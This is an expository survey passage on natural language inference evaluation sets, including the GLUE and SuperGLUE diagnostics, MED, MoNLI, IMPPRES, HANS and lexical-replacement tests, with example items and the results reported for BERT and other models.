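Some of the finer tags mark subtle distinctions. In examples of the kind covered by the restrictive-modifier tag, finishing all the homework due today does not entail finishing all the homework, because "due today" picks out only part of it. But getting rid of "all those pesky bedbugs" does entail getting rid of all those bedbugs, because "pesky" only expresses annoyance.

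Every pair appears twice, with each sentence serving once as the premise. One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The label is neutral when the first sentence is the premise, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight, and entailment when the second is. A model that only measures how similar the two sentences are must give the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong. Across the set, 42% of the labels are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction.

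Wang and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. They trained one simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses and another on MultiNLI hypotheses, and these scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic items, close to chance. This is good evidence that the diagnostic set lacks the clues that crowd workers left in those two datasets. It can't rule out clues peculiar to the diagnostic set, because neither classifier had trained on it.

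Six researchers then labeled a sample of 100 items and averaged 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The best baseline model scored 28. Most models did fairly well on universal quantification, apparently because noticing a word such as "all" was often enough. They did badly on downward monotone contexts, such as those created by "no" and "not". Wang and colleagues read the predictions and found that models treated a deleted word as a sign of entailment in sentences where deletion has the opposite effect.

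Wang and colleagues advise users to compare models on the same category, and not to compare one model's scores across categories. Experts chose the items by hand, so a lower score on logic than on predicate-argument structure may mean only that they wrote harder logic items. The mix of labels also differs, with entailments making up 49% of the items on predicate-argument structure and 35% of those on logic. Wang and colleagues remark that their models tended to do better on structure than on logic, but add that the numbers are not closely comparable. They also do not expect the overall score to predict performance in an application, because NLI has no natural mix of inputs that a test could reproduce.

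### SuperGLUE and the Winogender items

Systems overtook people on the main GLUE benchmark after about a year. By July 2019, the best system averaged 88.4, slightly above the estimated human average of 87.1. On the diagnostic set, however, the best result was 42, far below the human score of 80. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) therefore replaced most of the main tasks in *SuperGLUE* but kept the diagnostic items. SuperGLUE did not include MultiNLI, and its RTE task had only two labels, so they merged contradiction and neutral into non-entailment. People reached an accuracy of about 88% on this version. On a scale that again runs from 0 for guessing to 100, people scored 77 and a fine-tuned BERT model scored 23, or 38 with extra training on MultiNLI. These scores are not comparable with the GLUE diagnostic scores, which are based on three labels.

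SuperGLUE added a second diagnostic set to test whether a system's answers depend on gender, a concern that comes from applications. The set uses Winogender sentences, which contain a pronoun and more than one person it might refer to. For example, if the premise is "The mechanic told the customer that she had finished the repair" and the hypothesis is "The mechanic had finished the repair", changing "she" to "he" should not change the answer. The items come in minimal pairs that differ only in the pronoun's gender, and the *gender parity score* is the percentage of pairs for which a model gives the same answer to both items.

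A program that always answers "entailment" gets a perfect parity score, so the score means little without accuracy. In the first results, BERT had a parity score of 97.8, but its accuracy was 51.7%, about what guessing would give. Wang and colleagues add that a poor parity score is clear evidence of gender bias, but a good one does not show that a model is unbiased. This version of the items also has no examples with gender-neutral "they".

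### Recasting existing annotations

Experts take a long time to write examples, which is one reason the GLUE diagnostic set is small. Recasting avoids most of the writing by converting data that people have already annotated for another purpose. A template turns each annotation into a hypothesis, and the annotation also determines the label. In *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018) recast 13 existing data sets into 570,459 pairs covering seven phenomena.

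| Existing annotation | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether an event happened | I'll need to ponder | The pondering happened | non-entailment |
| a person's birthplace | Ward joined Tom in their native Perth | Ward was born in Perth | entailment |
| whether a sentence is a pun | Kim heard masks have no face value | Kim heard a pun | entailment |

The other phenomena are the types of thing that names refer to, pronouns and gender, positive or negative opinion, and the way a verb's meaning interacts with the grammar around it. For example, "Jo didn't remember that she ate" implies that Jo ate, while "Jo didn't remember to eat" implies that she didn't. The pronoun items are recast Winogender sentences, and SuperGLUE took its version of them from this collection.

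The total overstates the collection's breadth. More than half of the pairs (about 321,000) concern names, with hypotheses stating that something is a place, a person or an organisation. Only 464 concern pronouns. The choice of phenomena also depends heavily on existing annotations, so a phenomenon without a data set is hard to add.

Recasting can also preserve regularities in the original annotations. Hong Kong appears 130 times in the training data for names and is always a location, so a model can learn the answer without using the premise. A model given only the hypotheses scored 91.5% on names, against 92.5% for the same model given both sentences. The gap was 14 points on whether events happened, which makes that test more useful. Poliak describes a different fault in an earlier recast set, whose makers produced negative items by replacing a word with one that crowd workers had rejected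 as a paraphrase. Some of the rejected words were the wrong part of speech, which could make the sentence ungrammatical and reveal the answer.

Poliak and colleagues also tested a model trained only on MultiNLI. It scored about 70% on MultiNLI but only 53% on names and 55% on events. Always choosing one label would score 50% on either of those two. They suggest that MultiNLI does not measure these abilities. This is plausible, but part of the drop may come from unfamiliar wording, since a crowd worker would not write a hypothesis like "The pondering happened".

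Later collections cover more phenomena. *Curriculum* (Chen and Gao, 2022) brings together data sets for 36 phenomena in the NLI format, so that researchers can test a model on all of them in the same way.

### How far the lists disagree

AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) compared English, Arabic and multilingual benchmarks, along with some for other languages, and found that they share neither category names nor a standard set of phenomena. The table shows where five familiar phenomena appear in FraCaS, in the single-phenomenon pairs that Bentivogli and colleagues made from RTE-5, in GLUE, and in the Chinese benchmark CLUE.

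| Phenomenon | FraCaS | Bentivogli and colleagues | GLUE | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | no section of its own | syntax | logic | its own category |
| Ellipsis | its own section | discourse | predicate-argument structure | none |
| Anaphora | its own section | discourse | predicate-argument structure | its own category |
| Monotonicity | within quantifiers | none | logic | its own category |
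| World knowledge | none | reasoning | knowledge | common sense |

Some of these differences are only in how the tags are grouped, and a user who has the finer tags can regroup the items. CLUE, however, has only its nine categories. In other cases the same tag means different things in different test sets. Yanaka and colleagues found this when they tried to reuse the monotonicity problems from FraCaS and GLUE, and they had to reclassify the problems by hand before combining them. FraCaS classifies a problem as upward or downward according to whether the hypothesis makes a phrase broader or narrower, while GLUE classifies it by the context in which the phrase stands. The step from "Some delegates finished the survey" to "Some delegates finished the survey on time" makes the phrase narrower, so FraCaS counts it as downward, but "some" creates an upward context, so GLUE counts it as upward.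 "Downward" scores from the two sets therefore cover different groups of problems.

AL Jallad and colleagues would like linguists to supervise a single global hierarchy, much like an ISO standard. Shared definitions would have saved Yanaka's team some work, but people may not all agree on one hierarchy, because a sentence can be a reasonable example of several phenomena at once. Wang and colleagues describe the GLUE categories as just one way of looking at the material and say they follow no particular linguistic theory. Benchmarks are also easy to misdescribe. A table in AL Jallad and colleagues' survey lists SuperGLUE as having no diagnostic set, when it has two.

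### Monotonicity: "every", "no" and "not"

Monotonicity is a good example of a phenomenon that comes from theory, because the theory gives an exact rule for the labels. The rule applies when a writer replaces a phrase with a broader or narrower one. "Animal" is broader than "dog", and "terrier" is narrower. "Barked" is broader than "barked loudly", since everything that barked loudly also barked.

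Let *A* be the set of dogs and *B* the set of things that barked loudly. "Every dog barked loudly" is true if *A* is inside *B* (*A* ⊆ *B*). Any subset of *A*, such as the terriers, is then also inside *B*, and *A* is also inside any larger set that contains *B*, such as the things that barked. So a true sentence of the form "every X Y" stays true if X is replaced with a narrower term or Y with a broader one.

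"No dog barked loudly" is true if the set of dogs (*A*) and the set of things that barked loudly (*B*) have no members in common (*A* ∩ *B* = ∅). Making either set larger can create a common member, but making one smaller can't, so "no" allows either term to be replaced with a narrower one.

| Change | From "Every dog barked loudly" | From "No dog barked loudly" |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" becomes "terrier" | entailment | entailment |
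| "dog" becomes "animal" | neutral | neutral |
| "barked loudly" becomes "barked" | entailment | neutral |
| "barked loudly" becomes "barked loudly all night" | neutral | entailment |

"Every" is therefore downward monotone in its first position and upward monotone in its second, while "no" is downward monotone in both. "Some" is upward in both positions, and "exactly three" is neither upward nor downward in either. Words such as "not", "without", "rarely" and "if" also create downward contexts. Placing one downward context inside another reverses the direction again. For example, "All workers joined for a dinner" entails "All new workers joined for a dinner", but "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner".

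The Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), built by Yanaka and colleagues, tests this with 5,382 items. They started with grammatically analysed sentences and used a program to mark each phrase as upward or downward based on the analysis. Crowd workers then saw a sentence with one phrase underlined and replaced that phrase with something more specific. They did not need to know any logic, because the label came from the rule, which was entailment if the phrase was in a downward position and non-entailment if it was in an upward one. The researchers kept a pair only if three other workers all chose the label given by the rule. Where possible, they also swapped premise and hypothesis to get a second item with the opposite label. This gave 4,068 items, and another 1,314 came from linguistics publications, GLUE and FraCaS.

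All three workers agreed with the rule for only 22% of the 15,339 pairs. Some of the rejected pairs were nonsense, such as one that replaced "Boston" with "yes", and workers could mark these as unnatural. Others were probably valid inferences that people find hard to accept. For example, "I saw a dog" logically implies "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but few people would draw that conclusion. MED's crowdsourced part therefore tests the logic that ordinary readers recognise, which makes its labels more trustworthy but narrows its coverage.

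The original results on MED and related sets date from 2019 and 2020 and concern models fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI, so they are weak evidence of how a large language model of 2026 would respond to the same items in a prompt. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, got 82.7% of the upward items right and 22.8% of the downward ones. With two labels, 22.8% is much worse than guessing, which suggests that BERT often applied the upward pattern to downward items. Of the 394 problems that every model got wrong, 148 were downward inferences with "few". When the researchers replaced "few" with "a few", which reverses the direction, BERT gave the same answers.

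Adding training examples only partly solved this problem. In *HELP* (2019), the same group had published a set of about 36,000 monotonicity pairs for training, most of them downward. Adding it to MultiNLI raised BERT's downward accuracy to 70.3% and lowered its upward accuracy only to 76.0%. But the results by tag show that accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7% on items that place one downward context inside another, so that the direction reverses twice. BERT seems to have learned that certain words reverse the direction without learning to work out how they combine.

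*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduces MoNLI, a narrower and more tightly controlled set. The researchers took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a broader or narrower noun from WordNet, a database of relations between words. In one pair, the first sentence says that three children are not holding plants, and the second says that they are not holding flowers. The label is entailment from the first sentence to the second and neutral in the other direction. Removing "not" from both sentences swaps the two labels. Of the 2,678 items, 1,202 have the replaced noun under "not" and 1,476 do not.

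BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 94.4% on the items without negation and 2.2% on those with negation. Adding MultiNLI to the training data made almost no difference, although about 18,000 of MultiNLI's pairs have negation in both sentences. Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on some of the negated items and tested it on others with different nouns. The model scored 90.0% on these and lost hardly any accuracy on SNLI, so the original failure came largely from the training data.

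This success was on MoNLI, which tests a narrower range of phenomena than MED. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021), which uses both sets, points out that "not" is the only downward operator in MoNLI, while MED also includes quantifiers and other determiners. Geiger and colleagues also explain that a very short procedure can solve MoNLI perfectly by finding the relation between the two nouns and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". The procedure never has to check which part of the sentence "not" applies to, so it would fail on "The children who are not tired are holding flowers", where "not" applies to "tired" and doesn't affect "flowers".

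### Presupposition and implicature: IMPPRES

The inferences in MED and MoNLI depend on what sentences strictly mean. People also draw conclusions from what a speaker takes for granted or chooses not to say. IMPPRES, by Jeretič and colleagues, tests these two kinds of inference with more than 25,000 pairs. A program generated the pairs from templates written by linguists.

"Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat. Unlike an ordinary entailment, the presupposition usually still holds when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. IMPPRES includes such variations, which FraCaS left out. Each group of items has five premises: the plain sentence, a negation with "didn't", a statement that the yawn is possible, a question, and a conditional beginning with "if".

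The program pairs every premise with three hypotheses, which makes 15 pairs. "Jo has a cat" is an entailment, "Jo doesn't have a cat" is a contradiction and "Amy has a cat" is neutral, whichever premise comes before it. Four control pairs combine the last four premises with the hypothesis that Jo's cat yawned, which is a contradiction after "didn't" and neutral after the other three. A model that ignores "didn't" or the question mark may get the presupposition right by accident, but it will fail the controls.

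An implicature is a conclusion that a speaker suggests without stating it. Someone who says "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo didn't eat all of it, because a speaker who knew that Jo had would normally have said so. Unlike an entailment, an implicature can be withdrawn without contradiction, and the speaker could add, "In fact, Jo ate all of it." Many pairs therefore have two defensible labels, and IMPPRES records both.

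| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo ate some of the cake | Jo didn't eat all of the cake | neutral | entailment |
| Jo ate some of the cake | Jo ate all of the cake | neutral | contradiction |
| Jo ate all of the cake | Jo ate some of the cake | entailment | contradiction |
| Jo ate all of the cake | Jo ate none of the cake | contradiction | contradiction |

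The last row is a control, on which the two readings agree. Other parts of the set replace "some" and "all" with pairs such as "or" and "and", "good" and "excellent", or "run" and "sprint".

Jeretič and colleagues tested a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. On "some" and "all", 55% of its answers matched the pragmatic labels, 36% matched the logical ones and 9% matched neither. It gave more pragmatic answers when "some" was in the premise, and fewer when the sentences contained negation. This mixture is hard to mark right or wrong because people also infer "not all" from "some" in some contexts and not in others. The results for "good" and "excellent" were easier to interpret. BERT treated the two words as synonyms, so it lacked the distinction in meaning that the implicature depends on.

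BERT did either very well or very badly on each type of presupposition. It always inferred from a phrase like "Jo's cat" that Jo had a cat, but it almost never inferred from "Both flowers that bloomed died" that exactly two flowers had bloomed. When it inferred a presupposition from the plain sentence, it usually also did so from the negated sentence or the question, with an accuracy of at least 80%.

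This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a much simpler model that adds up representations of the individual words and ignores their order reached at least 90% on the same test. The researchers suggest that word order hardly matters here, because a phrase like "Jo's cat" carries its presupposition almost anywhere in a sentence. There are exceptions, but IMPPRES does not test them. No model reliably recognised the neutral hypotheses, such as the one about Amy. High scores on the entailed hypotheses may therefore come partly from a general tendency to answer "entailment" when two sentences look alike.

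### What a tag can and cannot isolate

One objection to all these sets is that no item tests only one thing. To answer an item tagged "negation" correctly, a model must also handle its vocabulary and grammar. In one GLUE pair, the timing of a meeting "has not been set" in the first sentence and "has not been considered" in the second. The second entails the first because people consider a time before they set it and "not" reverses the direction of the inference. The pair therefore has tags for both word-level entailment and downward monotonicity, and a wrong answer does not show which of them caused the error.

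The objection is correct about individual items, and Wang and colleagues largely accept it in the GLUE paper. The four category counts add up to 1,440 for about 1,100 items, so many items belong to more than one category. They also note that every item needs some world knowledge, though only 284 are tagged for it. The tags are also incomplete. So many inferences depend on monotonicity that the annotators did not always tag it, fearing that this would make the logic category meaningless.

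The objection is much weaker against a comparison between matched items. MoNLI's two halves use the same source of sentences and the same kind of word replacement. BERT scored 94.4% on the half without "not", which shows that it could handle the relations between the nouns, so gaps in its vocabulary can't explain its 2.2% on the other half. Geiger and colleagues also used only replacement nouns that occur in SNLI's training data, which makes unfamiliar words an unlikely cause. Jeretič and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each group of items, counting a correct answer about a negated sentence only if the model has passed the control for negation and identified the presupposition in the plain sentence.

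Matching also has drawbacks. It works best with short, regular sentences, and the makers can control only for explanations they have thought of. A BERT model with no pretraining reached 62.3% on MoNLI's negated items after fine-tuning, where guessing would give 50%, so MoNLI still contained some unintended clue. A broad set like GLUE covers far more of the language, but its tags are better for choosing which items to read than for measuring separate abilities.

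## Generating pairs from templates: the HANS set

The matched items in MoNLI come from changing one noun at a time in existing sentences. Templates give researchers more control, because they write the sentence frame themselves and a program fills the slots from fixed word lists. McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from templates to test whether models trained on MultiNLI rely on three particular shortcuts.

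### Three shortcuts and why MultiNLI invites them

With each shortcut, a model answers "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats material from the premise.

| Shortcut | The model answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is | Premise and hypothesis for which this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise, in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
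| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

The three shortcuts are nested. Every constituent case is also a subsequence case, because a clause is an unbroken run of words in the premise. Every subsequence case is also a lexical overlap case, because such a run contains only words from the premise. "The artist slept" falls under all three. "The actor danced" is a subsequence case but not a constituent case, because the subject of "danced" in the premise is the whole phrase "the doctor near the actor". A model that relies on lexical overlap should therefore fail in all three parts of HANS, while a model that relies only on constituents should fail only in the constituent part.

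McCoy and colleagues searched MultiNLI's training data for pairs to which the shortcuts apply and counted how often each one gives the right label.

| Shortcut | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Because of the nesting, the lexical overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts. The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the shortcut than they appear, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a separate rule about negation and still rely on overlap everywhere else. That rule doesn't cover the other 128 exceptions, out of roughly 393,000 pairs in total. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency"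 and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

These counts show that the shortcuts would work well on MultiNLI, but they don't show whether any model has learned them. To test that, McCoy and colleagues needed many more items on which the shortcuts fail.

### Building the set

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A program produced 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments. Without the entailments, a model could score 100% by always answering "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues also kept the three parts separate, so that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is an unbroken run of words from its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence part is a complete grammatical unit of its premise.

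Many of the 30 templates have several versions. In the generator program, *templates.py*, one of the relative clause templates has twelve, which differ in where the clause is attached and which nouns reappear in the hypothesis. A simpler template, with only one version, looks like this:

The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

N₁ and N₂ stand for nouns, P for a preposition, and V for a verb and any object it takes. To make an item, the program picks a word for each slot at random.

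| Slot | Choices in the program | Picked here |
|---|---|---|
| N₁ | 16 nouns, each in the singular or plural | manager |
| P | "near", "behind", "by", "in front of", "next to" | behind |
| N₂ | the same nouns as for N₁ | athletes |
| V | 8 verbs without an object, or 16 verbs followed by "the" and one of the same nouns | thanked the judge |

The premise is "The manager behind the athletes thanked the judge." The program copies everything from "the athletes" onwards to get the hypothesis, "The athletes thanked the judge." No one has to read the sentence to label the pair non-entailment, because the frame's grammar makes N₁ the subject of the verb whatever words fill the slots. The word lists allow 32 × 5 × 32 × (8 + 16 × 32) premises, or about 2.7 million, of which HANS needs only 1,000.

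Another template puts the prepositional phrase after the object. With the same words, it can produce the premise "The manager thanked the judge behind the athletes", which entails the hypothesis "The manager thanked the judge". To label both pairs correctly, a model has to identify which noun the phrase modifies.

Picking words at random can easily produce nonsense that reveals the answer. If the premise is "The student read the book" and the hypothesis is "The book read the student", a model can reject the hypothesis simply because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues avoided this by taking their core vocabulary from *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018), in which any noun can plausibly be the subject of any verb, or the object of any transitive verb. As a result, HANS consists largely of sentences about senators, bankers and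 tourists thanking, avoiding and recommending one another. McCoy and colleagues hand-picked the other words that some templates needed.

McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each construction that the item depends on. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only get this right reliably if it has learned that a whole clause can follow "believed". With the restriction, a model that fails on such an item has at least been trained on examples of the verb used in that way.

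HANS uses only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because McCoy and colleagues often could not decide between contradiction and neutral, as with the pair "The actor was helped by the judge" and "The actor helped the judge". Models trained on MultiNLI still choose from three labels, so they counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "non-entailment". Merging those two labels before training gave similar results.

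### The results in 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. They chose three because each represents a sentence differently, and BERT because it was among the best models of the time. Each group of three figures in the table gives the accuracy for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent items, in that order, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Model | How it represents a sentence | MultiNLI | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments |
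|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | as a collection of words without order | 72% | 99%, 100%, 97% | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| ESIM | as a sequence of words | 77% | 98%, 100%, 99% | 1%, 2%, 1% |
| SPINN | as a grammatical tree, supplied with the sentence | 67% | 96%, 96%, 93% | 2%, 6%, 11% |
| BERT | as words that are each interpreted in the context of all the others | 84% | 95%, 99%, 98% | 16%, 4%, 16% |

BERT scored about 97% on the entailments and 12% on the non-entailments, which averages to about 55% over the whole set. Guessing would give a similar average, but the scores on the two labels would be about the same. McCoy and colleagues had predicted high scores on entailments and low scores on non-entailments before running the models, which makes the result much stronger evidence than a low average would be.

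The result is less informative about DA than about the other models, because DA has no information about word order and so cannot distinguish "The senators mentioned the artist" from "The artist mentioned the senators". ESIM and BERT do have that information but still mostly predicted "entailment" for such pairs.

HANS cannot show exactly which rule a model follows, because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise in all of its items. A model that always treats complete overlap as entailment would fail the non-entailment items, but so would a model that only tends to answer "entailment" when two sentences look alike. The looser tendency is at least as plausible, since complete overlap occurs in well under 1% of MultiNLI's training pairs.

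BERT's results also varied a great deal between constructions. The table lists all 15 types of non-entailment.

| Part of HANS | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
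| | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
| | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
| | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
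| | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
| | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |
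| | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |

The 0% on subject-object swaps is the most striking result, because these are short, ordinary sentences that differ from their hypotheses only in who did what to whom. BERT was right 39% of the time when two nouns were joined by "and". It rejected the clause directly after "if" or "unless" about half the time but never rejected the other clause, although "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entails neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced. BERT may have learned that a clause beginning with "if" is doubtful without learning how a conditional works.

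BERT did worse on subsequence items (4%) than on constituent items (16%), although the constituent shortcut is a special case of the subsequence one. McCoy and colleagues suggest this could be because the constructions they picked for the subsequence items are harder, or because BERT follows the subsequence shortcut but makes exceptions for some types of clause.

These figures describe models from 2019. Many later models do better, but BERT still shows the pattern. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training averages 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% accuracy on the three groups of non-entailments.

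### How people did on the same items

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS, because a model's failure would mean little if people failed too. They divided the set into 114 categories, by template and by the particular word that an item depends on, such as "believed" or "thought", and gave 20 items from each category to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Every worker also answered ten very easy control items, such as whether a sentence entails itself. The researchers excluded the 105 of 200 workers who got at least one control wrong.

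The remaining 95 workers were right 76% of the time. Three linguists who had not heard of the project answered one item from each category and averaged 97%, which is good evidence that the labels are correct. The workers' score is well below the 92% that an earlier study found for the same kind of worker on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people too.

The distribution of the workers' errors matters more than their overall accuracy of 76%. They scored 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments. Somebody who understood half of the items and guessed the rest would score about 75% on both. Somebody who relied on word overlap would score close to 100% on entailments and close to zero on non-entailments, as BERT nearly did. The workers' errors therefore seem to come from haste or difficulty rather than from the shortcuts. Overall accuracy depends heavily on who takes part. The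 excluded workers spent 4.2 seconds on each item, less than half as long as the others, and including them would probably have lowered the average.

An even balance over the whole set could still hide a shortcut that people use on a few constructions. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin, although the violin was gathering dust and what Jerry played isn't stated. HANS has items of the same form, such as the one about the actors who presented and the doctors who arrived.

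### What templates provide

Templates let the maker of a test set control the grammar of every sentence, so the labels follow from the template and don't depend on a vote among annotators. The program that fills the templates can also print each sentence's grammatical analysis, which is how McCoy and colleagues supplied SPINN with its trees. It can generate many examples with very little extra work, so one lucky answer changes the score for a HANS construction by only a tenth of a percentage point, while in FraCaS it can noticeably change a section score. Most importantly, the maker can predict which items a model that uses a given shortcut will get wrong.

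This precision can reveal differences between models that other tests miss. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) compared four models based on BERT, two of which had extra training on the GLUE tasks. The four models' scores were close on MultiNLI (84% to 87%), on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues (74% to 77%), and on a set that replaces single words in SNLI sentences (92% to 95%). On the non-entailments in HANS, however, their scores ranged from 55% to 88% for lexical overlap and from 5% to 45% for constituents.

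Chien and Kalita credit part of this to the detailed templates, and the breakdown by construction supports their explanation. For example, the larger BERT model did far better than the smaller one on sentences with relative clauses. But some of the spread may be due to chance. The smaller BERT scored 55% on lexical overlap here and 16% in the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, and accuracy on HANS can differ considerably between training runs of the same model.

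### What templates cost

HANS has a very narrow vocabulary. Its core is 16 nouns for people and 24 verbs, always in the past tense, with a few short word lists added for particular templates. The sentences contain no names or numbers, and few have more than a dozen words. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow the same constructions in a newspaper. The problem is greatest for models trained on similar items. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT also improved on another group's word-overlap items, but much more on short ones than on long ones. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) treats this as overfitting to superficial properties of the HANS sentences.

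Templates can also introduce clues to the label. The program uses phrases such as "in the office" and "in the library" in only one template, which produces sentences like "The senators paid in the office danced" and always has the label non-entailment. A model trained only on MultiNLI can't have learned this pattern, but a model trained on HANS-like pairs could learn to label every hypothesis ending in such a phrase as non-entailment, without using the premise.

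The repeated structure makes the set look larger than it is. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained BERT ten times with different random settings and found that its answers to items from the same template tended to change together. If the answers had varied independently, changes on individual items would have largely cancelled out, and accuracy on HANS would have had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between runs. The actual standard deviation was 1.5 points. That is 15 times as large, which makes the variance about 230 times as large, so for judging how stable a score is, the 30,000 items are equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. It is safer to treat HANS as 30 separate tests, each measured very precisely, than as 30,000.

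Some of the sentences are also strange. The controls ensure that senators can dance and can be paid, but hardly anyone would write "The senators paid in the office danced". Three of the 15 types of non-entailment are garden-path sentences like this one, which readers tend to misparse at first. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) tested a far larger language model, whose lowest accuracy on any of the 30 constructions was 26%, for sentences like "The managers heard the secretary resigned". The paper notes that people often find the model's hardest cases confusing too, so failing such items is weak evidence that a model can't understand English.

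The strange garden-path sentences do not explain BERT's low scores on the non-entailments in 2019. Leaving out the three garden-path types raises its average only from about 12% to 14%, and some of its worst scores are on ordinary sentences, such as subject-object swaps and simple passives.

More recent template sets try to reduce these drawbacks while keeping the control that templates give. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) uses 8 to 12 templates for each construction and varies the word order, clause type and optional phrases so that no single pattern dominates. Its word lists are much larger, too large for anyone to check every combination, and one item built around "let alone" compares a robot with a knapsack. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) starts from problems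 in JSeM, an existing Japanese collection, and replaces their nouns, adjectives, verbs and numbers with slots. For instance, if the premise is that two people are about equally tall, it is unknown which of them is taller, and the label stays the same when the adjective or the people change. Zhou and colleagues recommend more variety in grammar and vocabulary, and say that checking generated items by hand helps make results more stable.

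## Altering existing pairs and writing pairs against a model

Templates can produce strange sentences, so many researchers instead take pairs from an existing corpus and change part of each one. Most of the wording stays ordinary, and each original pair serves as a control. If a model labels the original correctly and the altered version wrongly, the alteration is the likely cause. Other researchers pay people to write new hypotheses until a chosen model labels one wrongly.

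### Replacing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested whether models trained on SNLI had learned simple facts about vocabulary. They took premises from SNLI's training data and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise. A synonym or a broader term gives an entailment, as when "A little girl is very sad" becomes "A little girl is very unhappy". A term that excludes the original gives a contradiction, as when a man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar. The man could be holding both, but this pair counts as a contradiction because Glockner and colleagues kept SNLI's assumption that the two sentences describe the same event.

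The replacements came mainly from word lists for learners of English, in categories such as colours, countries and drinks. Every replacement also occurs in SNLI's training data, so a model can't fail simply because a word is new to it. Automatic replacement sometimes produces nonsense, for example when "Syria" replaces "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. The researchers therefore discarded any sentence in which the new word formed a two-word sequence that occurs fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. Three crowd workers then judged whether the sentences in each remaining pair describe the same event, whether the hypothesis adds information, and whether it is ungrammatical. The first two answers determined the label, and the researchers removed the pair if any worker judged the hypothesis ungrammatical.

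The finished set has 8,193 pairs. It is easier for people than SNLI, with an estimated human accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%, but it was much harder for the models of the time. Three models trained on SNLI scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on SNLI's own test set and between 51.9% and 65.6% on the new one, a loss of 22 to 33 percentage points. Adding MultiNLI to the training data reduced the loss to between 11 and 19 points. A fourth model, KIM, which adds information from WordNet to one of the other three, lost only 5 points, while the version without WordNet lost 22. Since the two models are otherwise very similar, missing knowledge about words probably caused most of the drop.

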